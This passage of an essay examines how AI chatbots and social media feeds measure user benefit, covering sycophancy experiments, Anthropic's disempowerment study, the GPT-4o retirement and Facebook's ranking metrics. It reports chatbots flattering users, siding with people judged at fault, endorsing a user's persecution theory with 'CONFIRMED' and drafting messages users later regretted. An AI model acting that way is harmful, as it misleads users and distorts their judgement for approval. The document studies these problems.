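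OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. It also added reminders to take breaks and alerts for parents. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI staff estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures include signs from any cause, so to estimate the harm from ChatGPT, researchers would need to know how many people would have shown them without it.

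### What agreement does to people who ask for advice

Most people who get a flattering answer don't become ill. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how flattering advice about personal conflicts affects them. They selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided that they had. On average, 11 AI models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the person had done or planned to do far more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time.

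The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of approving replies compared with disapproving ones, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

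| | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rating of the reply's quality | Likelihood of using the source again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral style (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about their own conflict (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

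People also trusted the approving source more. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Labelling the advice as AI-written made people trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

Someone who asks whether he treated his sister badly presumably wants to know the answer, and may want to keep on good terms with her. A reply that pleases him but leaves him wrongly sure of himself frustrates both desires, so on the informed-desire account his high rating is weak evidence that the reply served his interests. He may not realize that anything is wrong, since participants called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. A hedonist would weigh his relief against the quarrel that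 follows, which the experiments didn't measure.

The comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so neither version weighed the case on its merits. The researchers also chose to ask about ambiguous conflicts. Some participants in the live chat had therefore probably done nothing wrong, and the disapproving chatbot may have talked them into apologizing anyway. That experiment shows that a chatbot can sway people's judgement in either direction. The evidence that approval makes their judgement less accurate comes mainly from the imagined conflicts, and depends on trusting Reddit's verdict.

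The results also suggest that people tolerate criticism fairly well. In the live chat, participants rated the approving version only about 9% higher in quality than a chatbot instructed to condemn what they had done. Candid but fair replies might have been rated as highly as approving ones. But when training rewards approval, even a small preference can shape a model's behavior if it is consistent.

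An experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published online in October 2026, included an ordinary chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues had left out. The researchers had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about the study, that people enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking more fully. The ordinary model's results were similar to the affirming chatbot's on enjoyment and depth of thought.

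People wrote more to the challenging chatbot but enjoyed the affirming one more, so a company's choice between them would have depended on which of these it measured. For someone trying to understand a relationship, feeling that they have learned something may be a better sign of benefit than enjoyment, though it isn't the same as learning.

### Do ratings fall when a conversation goes wrong?

Ratings from real users are harder to interpret than experimental results, but they are what companies train their models on. Sharma and McCain, both at Anthropic, and their colleagues used software, not human readers, to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations. They looked for conversations that might leave a user holding false beliefs, making moral judgements that weren't authentically their own, or acting against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential". The definition is close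 to the informed-desire account because it depends on the user's own values and on whether the user has the facts.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to a user's theory that they were being persecuted. In other conversations, it wrote a user's romantic messages word for word and told the user when to send them.

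The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then told it that they regretted them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had acted against their values in this way received a much lower share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were still rated above average, probably because the users hadn't noticed that the beliefs were false.

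A user's rating can be a reasonable guide to harm she has discovered by the time she gives it. If a chatbot writes code that crashes, she finds out within minutes and presses thumbs-down. But if it wrongly assures her that her brother is jealous of her, she may not find out for years, and by then the company will have trained on her thumbs-up.

The ratings come from people who chose to leave them, so they support few conclusions about the typical user. A thumbs-up for a whole conversation also doesn't show which part of it pleased the user. No one knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Some people may want to be told what to do, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a lasting wish to defer, rather than a passing preference, could explain their result. People aren't necessarily worse off when they let someone they have good reason to trust decide for them.

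The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training would reward such replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft 32 answers to each, and picked the answers that scored highest with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. A company can apparently reduce the bias in raw ratings by combining them with other goals, but doing so didn't remove disempowering answers in this test.

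### How sycophantic are newer models?

The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. More recently, Anthropic searched about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user, for those in which people wanted personal guidance. An automatic classifier then checked these for signs of sycophancy, such as undeserved praise or giving way when challenged. It flagged 9% of them overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026).

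After Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on relationship guidance, it was sycophantic in that area half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. Developers can therefore reduce sycophancy when they measure it and train against it. In a simulation by Georgia Tech researchers that Lee describes, telling a chatbot not to simply agree also helped, cutting the number of replies that went along with a delusion by 73.8%.

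The difference between the 9% and the 51% on Reddit posts doesn't show that sycophancy has fallen by four-fifths, because the Reddit test used only cases where the person was judged to be wrong. Many people who ask Claude for guidance have done nothing wrong, so agreeing with them isn't sycophantic. The company also measured its own product with its own classifier. The figures for relationships and spirituality are the most useful, because they suggest that sycophancy persists where users find it hardest to check an answer.

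### What the public complaints got right

The April episode offers some support for trusting users. OpenAI's tests missed the fault or failed to stop it, but users identified it almost immediately, so at least some users can tell flattery from help.

The people who objected to the model may not have been the ones who liked it in A/B tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, and nobody polled the rest. Most people might have preferred the flattering version. If so, a strict believer in revealed preference would have to say that a loud minority took it away from them.

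More likely, the critics had better evidence. A woman who hears that her business idea is brilliant can't tell whether ChatGPT would say the same about a worse one. People who post their conversations online can see that it praises everybody, and the user with the soggy cereal cafe tested it with an idea he knew was bad. Their complaints were closer to considered preferences than a thumbs-up given right after a compliment.

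Complaints of this kind work only when the fault is obvious. People laughed at how effusive HH was, but GG, which was also sycophantic, stayed in use for months. Similarly, when users said goodbye to companion apps, the clingier replies made them want to quit, but "one more thing" didn't. A slightly flattering chatbot may do more damage in total than an absurdly flattering one, because fewer people object to it.

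### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which users had mocked in April, with GPT-5, which outside experts considered safer. Users protested against the change. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

Some of the protest was grief. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend, had cried all morning and asked to have it back as an option. Other complaints were practical. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, then lost it without notice. They found the new model less creative and less reliable on complex tasks. Some objected on principle to a company choosing their model for them. OpenAI (2026) said when it retired the model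 that subscribers had told it they needed more time to move work off it, such as generating creative ideas.

These users have a strong claim to know their own interests. They had used both models for real tasks, unlike people who press thumbs-up on a single answer. They gave specific reasons, paid to keep the old model and kept asking for it for months, so their preference was hardly a passing impulse. If researchers believe people who say that a break from Facebook did them good, they need a reason not to believe people who tried GPT-5 and say that GPT-4o was better for them.

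One possible reason is that GPT-4o had shaped its users' judgement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted a chatbot more after it took their side, and they thought it was fair. Someone who had spent a year with an agreeable model might therefore experience honest disagreement as coldness or incompetence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its removal, which would make their attachment a safety problem in itself. The paper also suggests that research on companion apps supports reading the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of what users had lost.

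That reading explains the tears better than it explains the lost work. A novelist whose prompts no longer produce usable drafts has a complaint that anyone can check. The reading is also too convenient for a company, which could use it to treat every objection to a new model as an effect of using the old one. It gives OpenAI reason to look for evidence beyond users' own verdicts, such as whether they see their friends or act on false beliefs, but not to ignore those verdicts.

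OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This suggests most people didn't miss it, but only subscribers could choose it. Even a small share can be many people: if ChatGPT had 300 million daily users, for example, 0.1% would be 300,000. The percentage also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to those who kept using it.

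The complaints of April and August may be compatible. In April people objected to a model that agreed with everything, and in August many objected to one that seemed cold. Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and warmth separately in one experiment. Whether the reply took people's side affected how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, informal style had no significant effect on either. A developer could therefore offer a friendly chatbot that still tells people when they are wrong, and many of the protesters might be content with it.

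OpenAI had commercial reasons to make ChatGPT warmer again. In October 2025, Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and it began letting customers choose personalities such as "candid" or "friendly". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company under that pressure has little reason to check whether a "friendly" chatbot has become one that just agrees with users, particularly if the friendlier version brings people back.

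Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users built their own imitations of GPT-4o before it disappeared. The campaign to save the model was still going in October 2026, when one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that people could run it themselves. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology article, quotes his complaint that OpenAI considers the model too outdated to keep but too valuable to give away. Publishing the weights would let attached users keep GPT-4o without OpenAI offering it to anyone new. People whose delusions the model had encouraged could also keep using it, with nobody watching for signs of a crisis.

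## Can a product measure benefit better?

OpenAI could learn something from thumbs-up ratings until it trained ChatGPT to get them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A proxy for benefit can track it for years, then stop tracking it once somebody tries to raise the proxy. A proxy can fail in two ways, and choosing a better proxy helps more with one than with the other.

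### How optimizing breaks a proxy

Ranking items by a proxy for benefit can select the very items for which the proxy is wrong. Suppose a platform has 1,000 videos. For 990 of them, watch times are spread evenly between 10 and 50 seconds, and each second watched corresponds to one point of benefit. The other ten are cliffhangers that hold people for 60 seconds and do them no good. Across all 1,000 videos, the correlation between watch time and benefit is 0.87, which would satisfy most researchers. But a feed that shows the ten videos with the longest watch times will show only the cliffhangers.

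Mark Zuckerberg described a real example of this in 2018, in a passage quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. He said that people engage more with a post, on average, the closer it gets to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

The other failure comes from changing what users do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Suppose people who use an app after seven days also tend to be using it after 60. A team that wants to raise the seven-day figure could send everyone a notification every seven days. More people would then open the app on the seventh day, but opening it would no longer be a sign that they like it.

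Even the order of a list can have this effect. Lerman describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people judged songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by downloads, early leaders attracted more downloads because people saw them first, and a song's quality no longer predicted its popularity well.

A feed may also have more lasting effects on people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. According to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), the effects persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. A feed that can shift people's politics might also shift their tastes,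 though this is an extrapolation from the reported effects. If it does, a survey of those tastes would partly measure the feed's influence.

A better proxy reduces the first problem because fewer devices like cliffhangers can score well on it without benefiting people. It helps less with the second, because a product can influence what people approve of as well as what they click on.

### Asking people what they want to see

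The most obvious alternative to measuring engagement is to ask people what they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people with what they said they wanted. The algorithm was a success by revealed preference. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed.

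The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, keeping them hidden in the meantime. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because the second set came from accounts people had chosen to follow, the comparison partly separates the algorithm's effect from users' own choices.

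| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
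| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

The last two rows matter most. People slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but the political tweets it chose were much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations) than those they would have seen in chronological order, and people wanted them less. The audit therefore shows that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want in politics, but not in general.

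Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten of the roughly twenty they had asked about. This feed contained less anger and partisanship, and people felt happier reading it. But it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side. It also cut hostility towards the reader's own side but left hostility towards opponents about as common as before, evidently because people dislike insults less when they are aimed at someone else.

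The simulation may have had few civil tweets from political opponents to show, because it chose from only twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets removed much of the hostility without narrowing the range of political views people saw. The researchers chose that rule themselves rather than basing it on what users said they wanted.

It is also debatable how carefully people had considered these preferences. Someone answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is thinking harder than someone scrolling, but is still answering on the spot. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a measure that should be less sensitive to the moment. They gave 715 X users a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers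 with the posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed reflected their values. The posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values, according to a passage of the paper quoted by 404 Media.

According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), this happens because people are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, and the algorithm treats an angry reply as a request for more. The result also suggests that platforms already have a fairly good record of considered preference in the list of accounts each person follows, though an imperfect one, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

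People can also say directly what feed they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants configured feeds around their own values, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement ranking. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished news that draws engagement from news that an ideal feed would put first. But their answers partly reflected views about what other people ought to see. A person may sincerely want a feed full of serious reporting because she thinks it would be good for the country, yet enjoy that feed less.

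### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank posts by the "meaningful social interactions" they produced. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as helping people connect more with each other and consume less media alone. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that contact with other people was better for well-being than passive viewing, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

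The company also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites internal documents showing that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. In a training video, one employee made the revealed preference argument that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

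Facebook gave each interaction points to measure how meaningful it was. A like was worth 1, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30. The company reduced the score for interactions between people who weren't close, multiplying it by 0.3 for strangers. Whether kind or furious, a substantial comment from a stranger therefore earned 9 points, nine times as much as a friend's like.

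The weights had some basis in what users said. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and put the first version together in just over a month. But one outside researcher noted that the internal document didn't mention asking about the content of posts or comments. People may well have valued the average comment in 2017, but the company then looked for posts that attracted many comments, and some of the posts that did so most reliably were ones that started arguments.

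A BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. The people complaining had an interest in their own reach, but Facebook's data scientists came to similar conclusions. Publishers and politicians were gaming Facebook's measure by producing more of the posts on which it was wrong, whereas in the workshop example of weekly notifications the company gamed its own measure.

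The change also did some good. Internal research found that people got more meaning from posts shared by close connections than from those shared by distant acquaintances, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction. But in Facebook's repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

How much time Facebook gave up is unclear. Facebook (2018) announced that it had reduced use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%, according to Fortune (2018). That is about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. But the company attributed the drop to changes in late 2017, such as showing fewer viral videos, and Computerworld notes that it came before the News Feed overhaul. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined after the overhaul, while an internal note cited by Metz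 says that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook. In tests, the number of daily users mostly went up, so the overhaul was a smaller sacrifice than Zuckerberg's announcement suggested.

Facebook was slow to correct the formula. When staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change but didn't want to launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure Facebook had adopted for the sake of users' well-being. That measure had become a reason not to act on evidence that the feed was harming them.

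At least one correction didn't reduce engagement. Facebook had counted an "angry" reaction as worth five likes, but later cut this to 1.5 and, in 2020, to zero. According to Nieman Lab (2021), people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook didn't change.

### Surveys and quality ratings

Facebook used surveys to set the points for each kind of interaction. A platform can instead ask users about individual posts and rank posts by the answers. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already did this, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time. These surveys have the advantage of sampling users at random, whereas a small minority of users produce most likes and comments.

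Few people see a survey about any given post, so the platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. They can still be useful. If answers and predictions follow a normal distribution, picking the post with the highest prediction out of 100 would improve the expected answer by about half a standard deviation. But the feed is then optimizing a prediction of survey answers, which are themselves only a proxy for benefit. The cliffhangers also reached the top because the feed selected hard on a weak prediction.

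The wording of survey questions and answer options also matters. Platforms get different answers when they ask users whether a post makes them angry than when they ask whether it would make people angry. Most people give almost anything four or five out of five, so YouTube offered mainly positive ratings, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

A product can also rate quality without asking its users. Google pays people to assess search results against written guidelines, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Such ratings can catch falsehoods that readers enjoy and believe. They can also make a ranked feed better than an unranked one. In the 2020 test of roughly chronological feeds, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Facebook's normal ranking penalized such sources much more than the chronological feed did.

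Another signal of quality is approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Twitter used this signal for the notes that users write to correct misleading posts, and found that notes with support from both sides were rated more helpful. The signal rewards common ground, which the feed built from stated preferences failed to do.

Platforms have an incentive to use these signals if doing so also brings people back. In 2024, participants in the workshop said that using quality ratings often increased long-term retention and that using some surveys did too, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence about surveys. Several papers from platforms have since reported results. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), engineers used questionnaire answers to help rank videos in a short-video app. In a seven-day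 test, reported satisfaction, retention and watch time all improved. The gain in reported satisfaction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company had trained the system to improve questionnaire answers.

*SaFRO* (2026) reports a longer test, run for two months on 10% of search traffic at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. When results were ranked by predicted satisfaction, people reworded their searches less often, and the gain in retention over the old, engagement-based system kept growing for 60 days. Less rewording is a fairly direct sign that people found what they wanted. There is no equally good signal for scrolling, because few people open a video feed with a task they can finish.

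Companies can also redefine satisfaction until it means engagement. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) lists time in the app, watch time, views and likes among its "user satisfaction metrics". *SWIM* (2026) reports a new ranking method that raised time on Kuaishou by 0.351%. Users average more than two hours a day, so that is at least 25 extra seconds a day each. The engineers count this as a gain in engagement and retention, but neither figure measures whether anyone wanted the extra time.

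### Retention and longer tests

Retention looks like a better proxy than time spent because a person has to decide to come back, but it takes longer to measure. The participants in the 2026 workshop said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, half of the eventual effect on the number of daily users may take about a month to appear. If the effect builds up at a steadily slowing rate, a one-week test would capture about 15% of it.

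A company that ends an experiment early can miss the long-term effects of a change. When Facebook sent some users only the notifications it considered relevant, they spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more than the comparison group. A team that stopped after a few weeks would have gone back to sending more notifications. Microsoft found a similar pattern when it deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results. They put more effort into rewording their queries, which an analyst might have mistaken for greater interest, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

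Reversals like these are unusual. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Participants thought that the published literature exaggerates how common reversals are because they make good stories. But reversals do sometimes occur when a company changes the quality or relevance of content, which is where critics think engagement is a misleading measure. Longer tests might therefore change few of a company's decisions, but those could include some of the most important.

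Even in a long test, people may keep returning for reasons other than benefit. When Pinterest tested badges, the small markers that tell people there is something new to see, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. The badges presumably worked by reminding people, so this increase is not evidence that Pinterest had become more worthwhile. Habit, friends who are still on the app, or attachment to a companion can also keep people returning. Facebook's result is open to a similar doubt, since people who receive fewer notifications may be less likely to switch them all off, so Facebook can keep using notifications to bring them back.

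Short tests also tend to oversample very active users and can miss people who aren't using the product at the time, such as someone who deleted the app last year because it was ruining her evenings.

### What it takes to steer a feed

A platform could let people correct its guesses about what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes how much effort this takes when an algorithm maximizes engagement and learns from what people watch. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each person has a reflective self, which decides whether to start a video, and an impulsive self, which decides how long to keep watching.

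Suppose there are two kinds of video. Tempting videos hold a user's attention twice as long as the others, but are worth less to her, 8 compared with 10. Most other people like the tempting videos, so the algorithm shows her those by default. To make it switch, she has to turn them down more than half the time. If she accepted exactly half, they would produce as much viewing time as the videos she prefers.

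Refusing is costly. If she skips a tempting video, she loses 8 now and gains 2 on each later video, so she needs four more videos to break even. In general, steering is worthwhile only if she looks ahead further than

*r*(better) / (*r*(better) − *r*(tempting))

videos, where *r* is what each kind is worth to her. Here that is 10/2, or five. If the tempting videos were worth 9, it would be ten. A person who doesn't look that far ahead does best, by her own short-sighted reckoning, to watch whatever comes, and the algorithm ends up training her. The burden is greatest when the tempting videos are nearly as good as the others, though she then also loses less on each one by giving in.

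A "not interested" button can make this much easier. Suppose the nuisance of the extra click subtracts 0.5 from the value she gets. She can then signal what she wants without refusing every tempting video, and in this example the required foresight falls from 5 videos to 3.25. Pressing the button has to take some effort, because the effort shows that she means it. This assumes that the algorithm models users' strategies perfectly and that users know what each video is worth to them, so real feeds are probably harder to steer.

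People seldom use such buttons. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few percent of users use any ranking control apart from following accounts. On one platform, though, making a control easier to find increased its use up to tenfold. The few signals people do send are informative. When Facebook used clicks on the "X" that hides a post to predict what other people would dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral posts became 8–10% less common.

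People also use these signals for purposes the designers didn't intend. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw. Some campaigns ask supporters to like and comment on work they believe the algorithm suppresses. In the paper's model, such protests can improve recommendations for users with minority tastes. They also increase the platform's engagement figures, so a company could mistake a protest against its feed for satisfaction with it.

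### What AI companies say they optimize for

Chatbot companies have stated their goals more explicitly than most social media companies. In an August 2025 post called *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

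Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how the company wants Claude to behave, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. We return to such a friend because they add something to our lives, not out of compulsion. The constitution accepts reliance on Claude where the person would endorse it on reflection, which comes close to making considered preference the test.

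Both companies have good reason to reject session length, but rejecting it leaves the question of what to measure instead.

The evidence on whether OpenAI keeps to its statement is mixed. According to employees, it favoured one version of the April 2025 update partly because people came back to it more, and the target of 5% more daily users came two months after the statement. Neither strictly contradicts the statement, which allows OpenAI to count return visits. That allowance is a weakness, because return visits can rise with dependence as well as with usefulness. OpenAI's decision to replace GPT-4o with a less validating model, despite the protests, is better evidence that it will sometimes give up approval for users' sake.

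For Anthropic, the best evidence is that it measured Claude's sycophancy, published the results and trained a later model to reduce it. This shows that the company acts on one case where what users approve of differs from what benefits them, but not how much retention matters when it decides which model to release. To judge either company, outsiders would need to know which measures can stop a launch, and whether any has stopped one that was popular with users.

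### The proxies compared

| Proxy | What it records | Account of well-being it fits best | How it fails | Cost to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | How long people watch or chat | Simplest desire theory | Counts impulse as wanting | Almost nothing |
| Weighted interactions | Comments, shares and reactions | Simplest desire theory, or an objective list that includes contact with friends | Counts quarrels as connection | Almost nothing once someone has set the weights |
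| Thumbs-up ratings | Approval of an answer | Desire theory, if the user knows the facts | Rewards flattery and errors that users can't detect | Low, but few people respond |
| Surveys about single items | Whether people want more like this | Informed desire, loosely | Depends on wording and weak predictions | Interrupts users |
| Next-day endorsement or regret | Judgement after the event | Informed desire | Memory, and ideas about what one ought to want | High, with few answers |
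| Quality ratings | Raters' view of an item | Objective list | Puts the rater's values in place of the user's | High where people do the rating |
| Retention | Whether people come back | Informed desire, if leaving is easy | Counts habit, reminders and friends' presence | Cheap data but slow tests |
| User controls | Blocks, settings and requests to see less | Informed desire | Few people use them, and defaults decide for the rest | Low |
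| Well-being surveys | Mood, loneliness or life satisfaction | Hedonism, for questions about mood | Too imprecise for most product decisions | Very large samples |

Combining proxies helps when they fail in different cases, as watch time and next-day surveys often do. But time spent, ratings, surveys and retention can all look good even when a chatbot has convinced someone of a flattering falsehood, or when someone uses an app only because their friends do.

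Companies can make measures of well-being more useful by asking narrower questions. An internal Instagram study found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not affect general well-being. One workshop participant said that a platform can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that raising teenagers' general well-being is quite difficult. Most accounts of well-being would count less harassment as a benefit, so a company can work on reducing harassment without first settling what well-being is.

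### Who decides which signal counts?

A product team can't leave open which of a person's conflicting wishes is the real one, as philosophers can, because it has to show the feed in some order. A team that ranks by watch time alone is also deciding which wishes count, because it gives every other signal a weight of zero.

At Facebook, employees have made such decisions. Data scientists took a few weeks to choose how many points a comment was worth. Before Facebook cut the weight on the "angry" reaction to zero, staff asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. Former employees have said that the company picked the survey question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, users' answers supported a judgement the company had already made, though reducing misinformation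 may have been right.

When a company lets users decide, the result depends heavily on how it asks. Internal Meta research found that when people had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did so. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure shows how many people would prefer to see likes. Many users seem to keep whichever setting they are given, so the company's choice of default determines the outcome for about a third of users.

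A company could reduce its influence by asking everyone to try two or three whole feeds for a week each, then choose one, and applying the choice from the next day. The young adults who described their ideal news feeds thought about balance across the whole feed, which buttons on single posts can't capture. Some workshop participants hoped that AI assistants would let people describe the feed they want in their own words. Others doubted that people who ignore buttons would write a description.

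Readers' choices can also conflict with other people's interests. Many people in the Twitter audit were content to read attacks on their political opponents. If a platform shows fewer of these attacks because they make public life worse, it is restricting readers for other people's sake rather than their own. That may be justified, but the platform shouldn't describe it as giving readers what they really want.
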